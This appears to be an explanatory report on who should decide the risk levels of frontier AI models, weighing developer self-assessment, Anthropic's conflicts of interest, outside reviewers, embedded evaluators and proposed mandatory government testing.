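There are good reasons for developers to assign levels to their own models. They can test a model without its safeguards and during training, before any outsider can use it. They also know which tools bring out its full ability, and can check internal records for signs of trouble. Giving more people access to a dangerous model also creates security risks. When OpenAI invited government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra, it had to recommend security controls to outside testers as well.

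But the developer has a stake in the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A higher level can mean delays, extra security and fewer customers. A developer can also benefit from announcing a higher level. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that the company raised over $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, nine days after announcing that it had met its AI research threshold. The Center argues that Anthropic used its progress in automating research to attract investors. Investors may like that threshold, but hardly any would welcome news that a model had reached CB-2.

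When deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement, such incentives can lead even an honest company to read ambiguous evidence in its own favour. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out its AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on its business. The Center for AI Safety thinks this isn't enough. It says Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the sole funder of the AI safety field, which discourages criticism. That claim is probably exaggerated, since the Center had organised a public statement against Anthropic and other donors also pay for safety research. Still, a reviewer who has no current financial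 interest to declare can hope for a future grant.

Outside review can still find faults. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Readers learn more from such a review than from approval alone, because they can see which part of the argument an informed critic found weak.

### Embedded evaluators

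In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. This could combine the developer's knowledge with some of an outsider's independence. Unlike a reviewer who only reads the company's report, an embedded evaluator might see tests the report left out or hear from staff who disagreed.

Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators without waiting for others. It had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which adds that a White House accord with the industry had advocated similar steps. But access doesn't give an evaluator the power to set a level. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, an external reviewer can publish a disagreement with a risk report, but the company's executives still decide.

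Amodei now wants legislation to go further. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Regulators could block a model's release, internal use or training if they found the risk unacceptable. A developer could still assign its model any level, but it would no longer have the final say on whether to train, use or release it.
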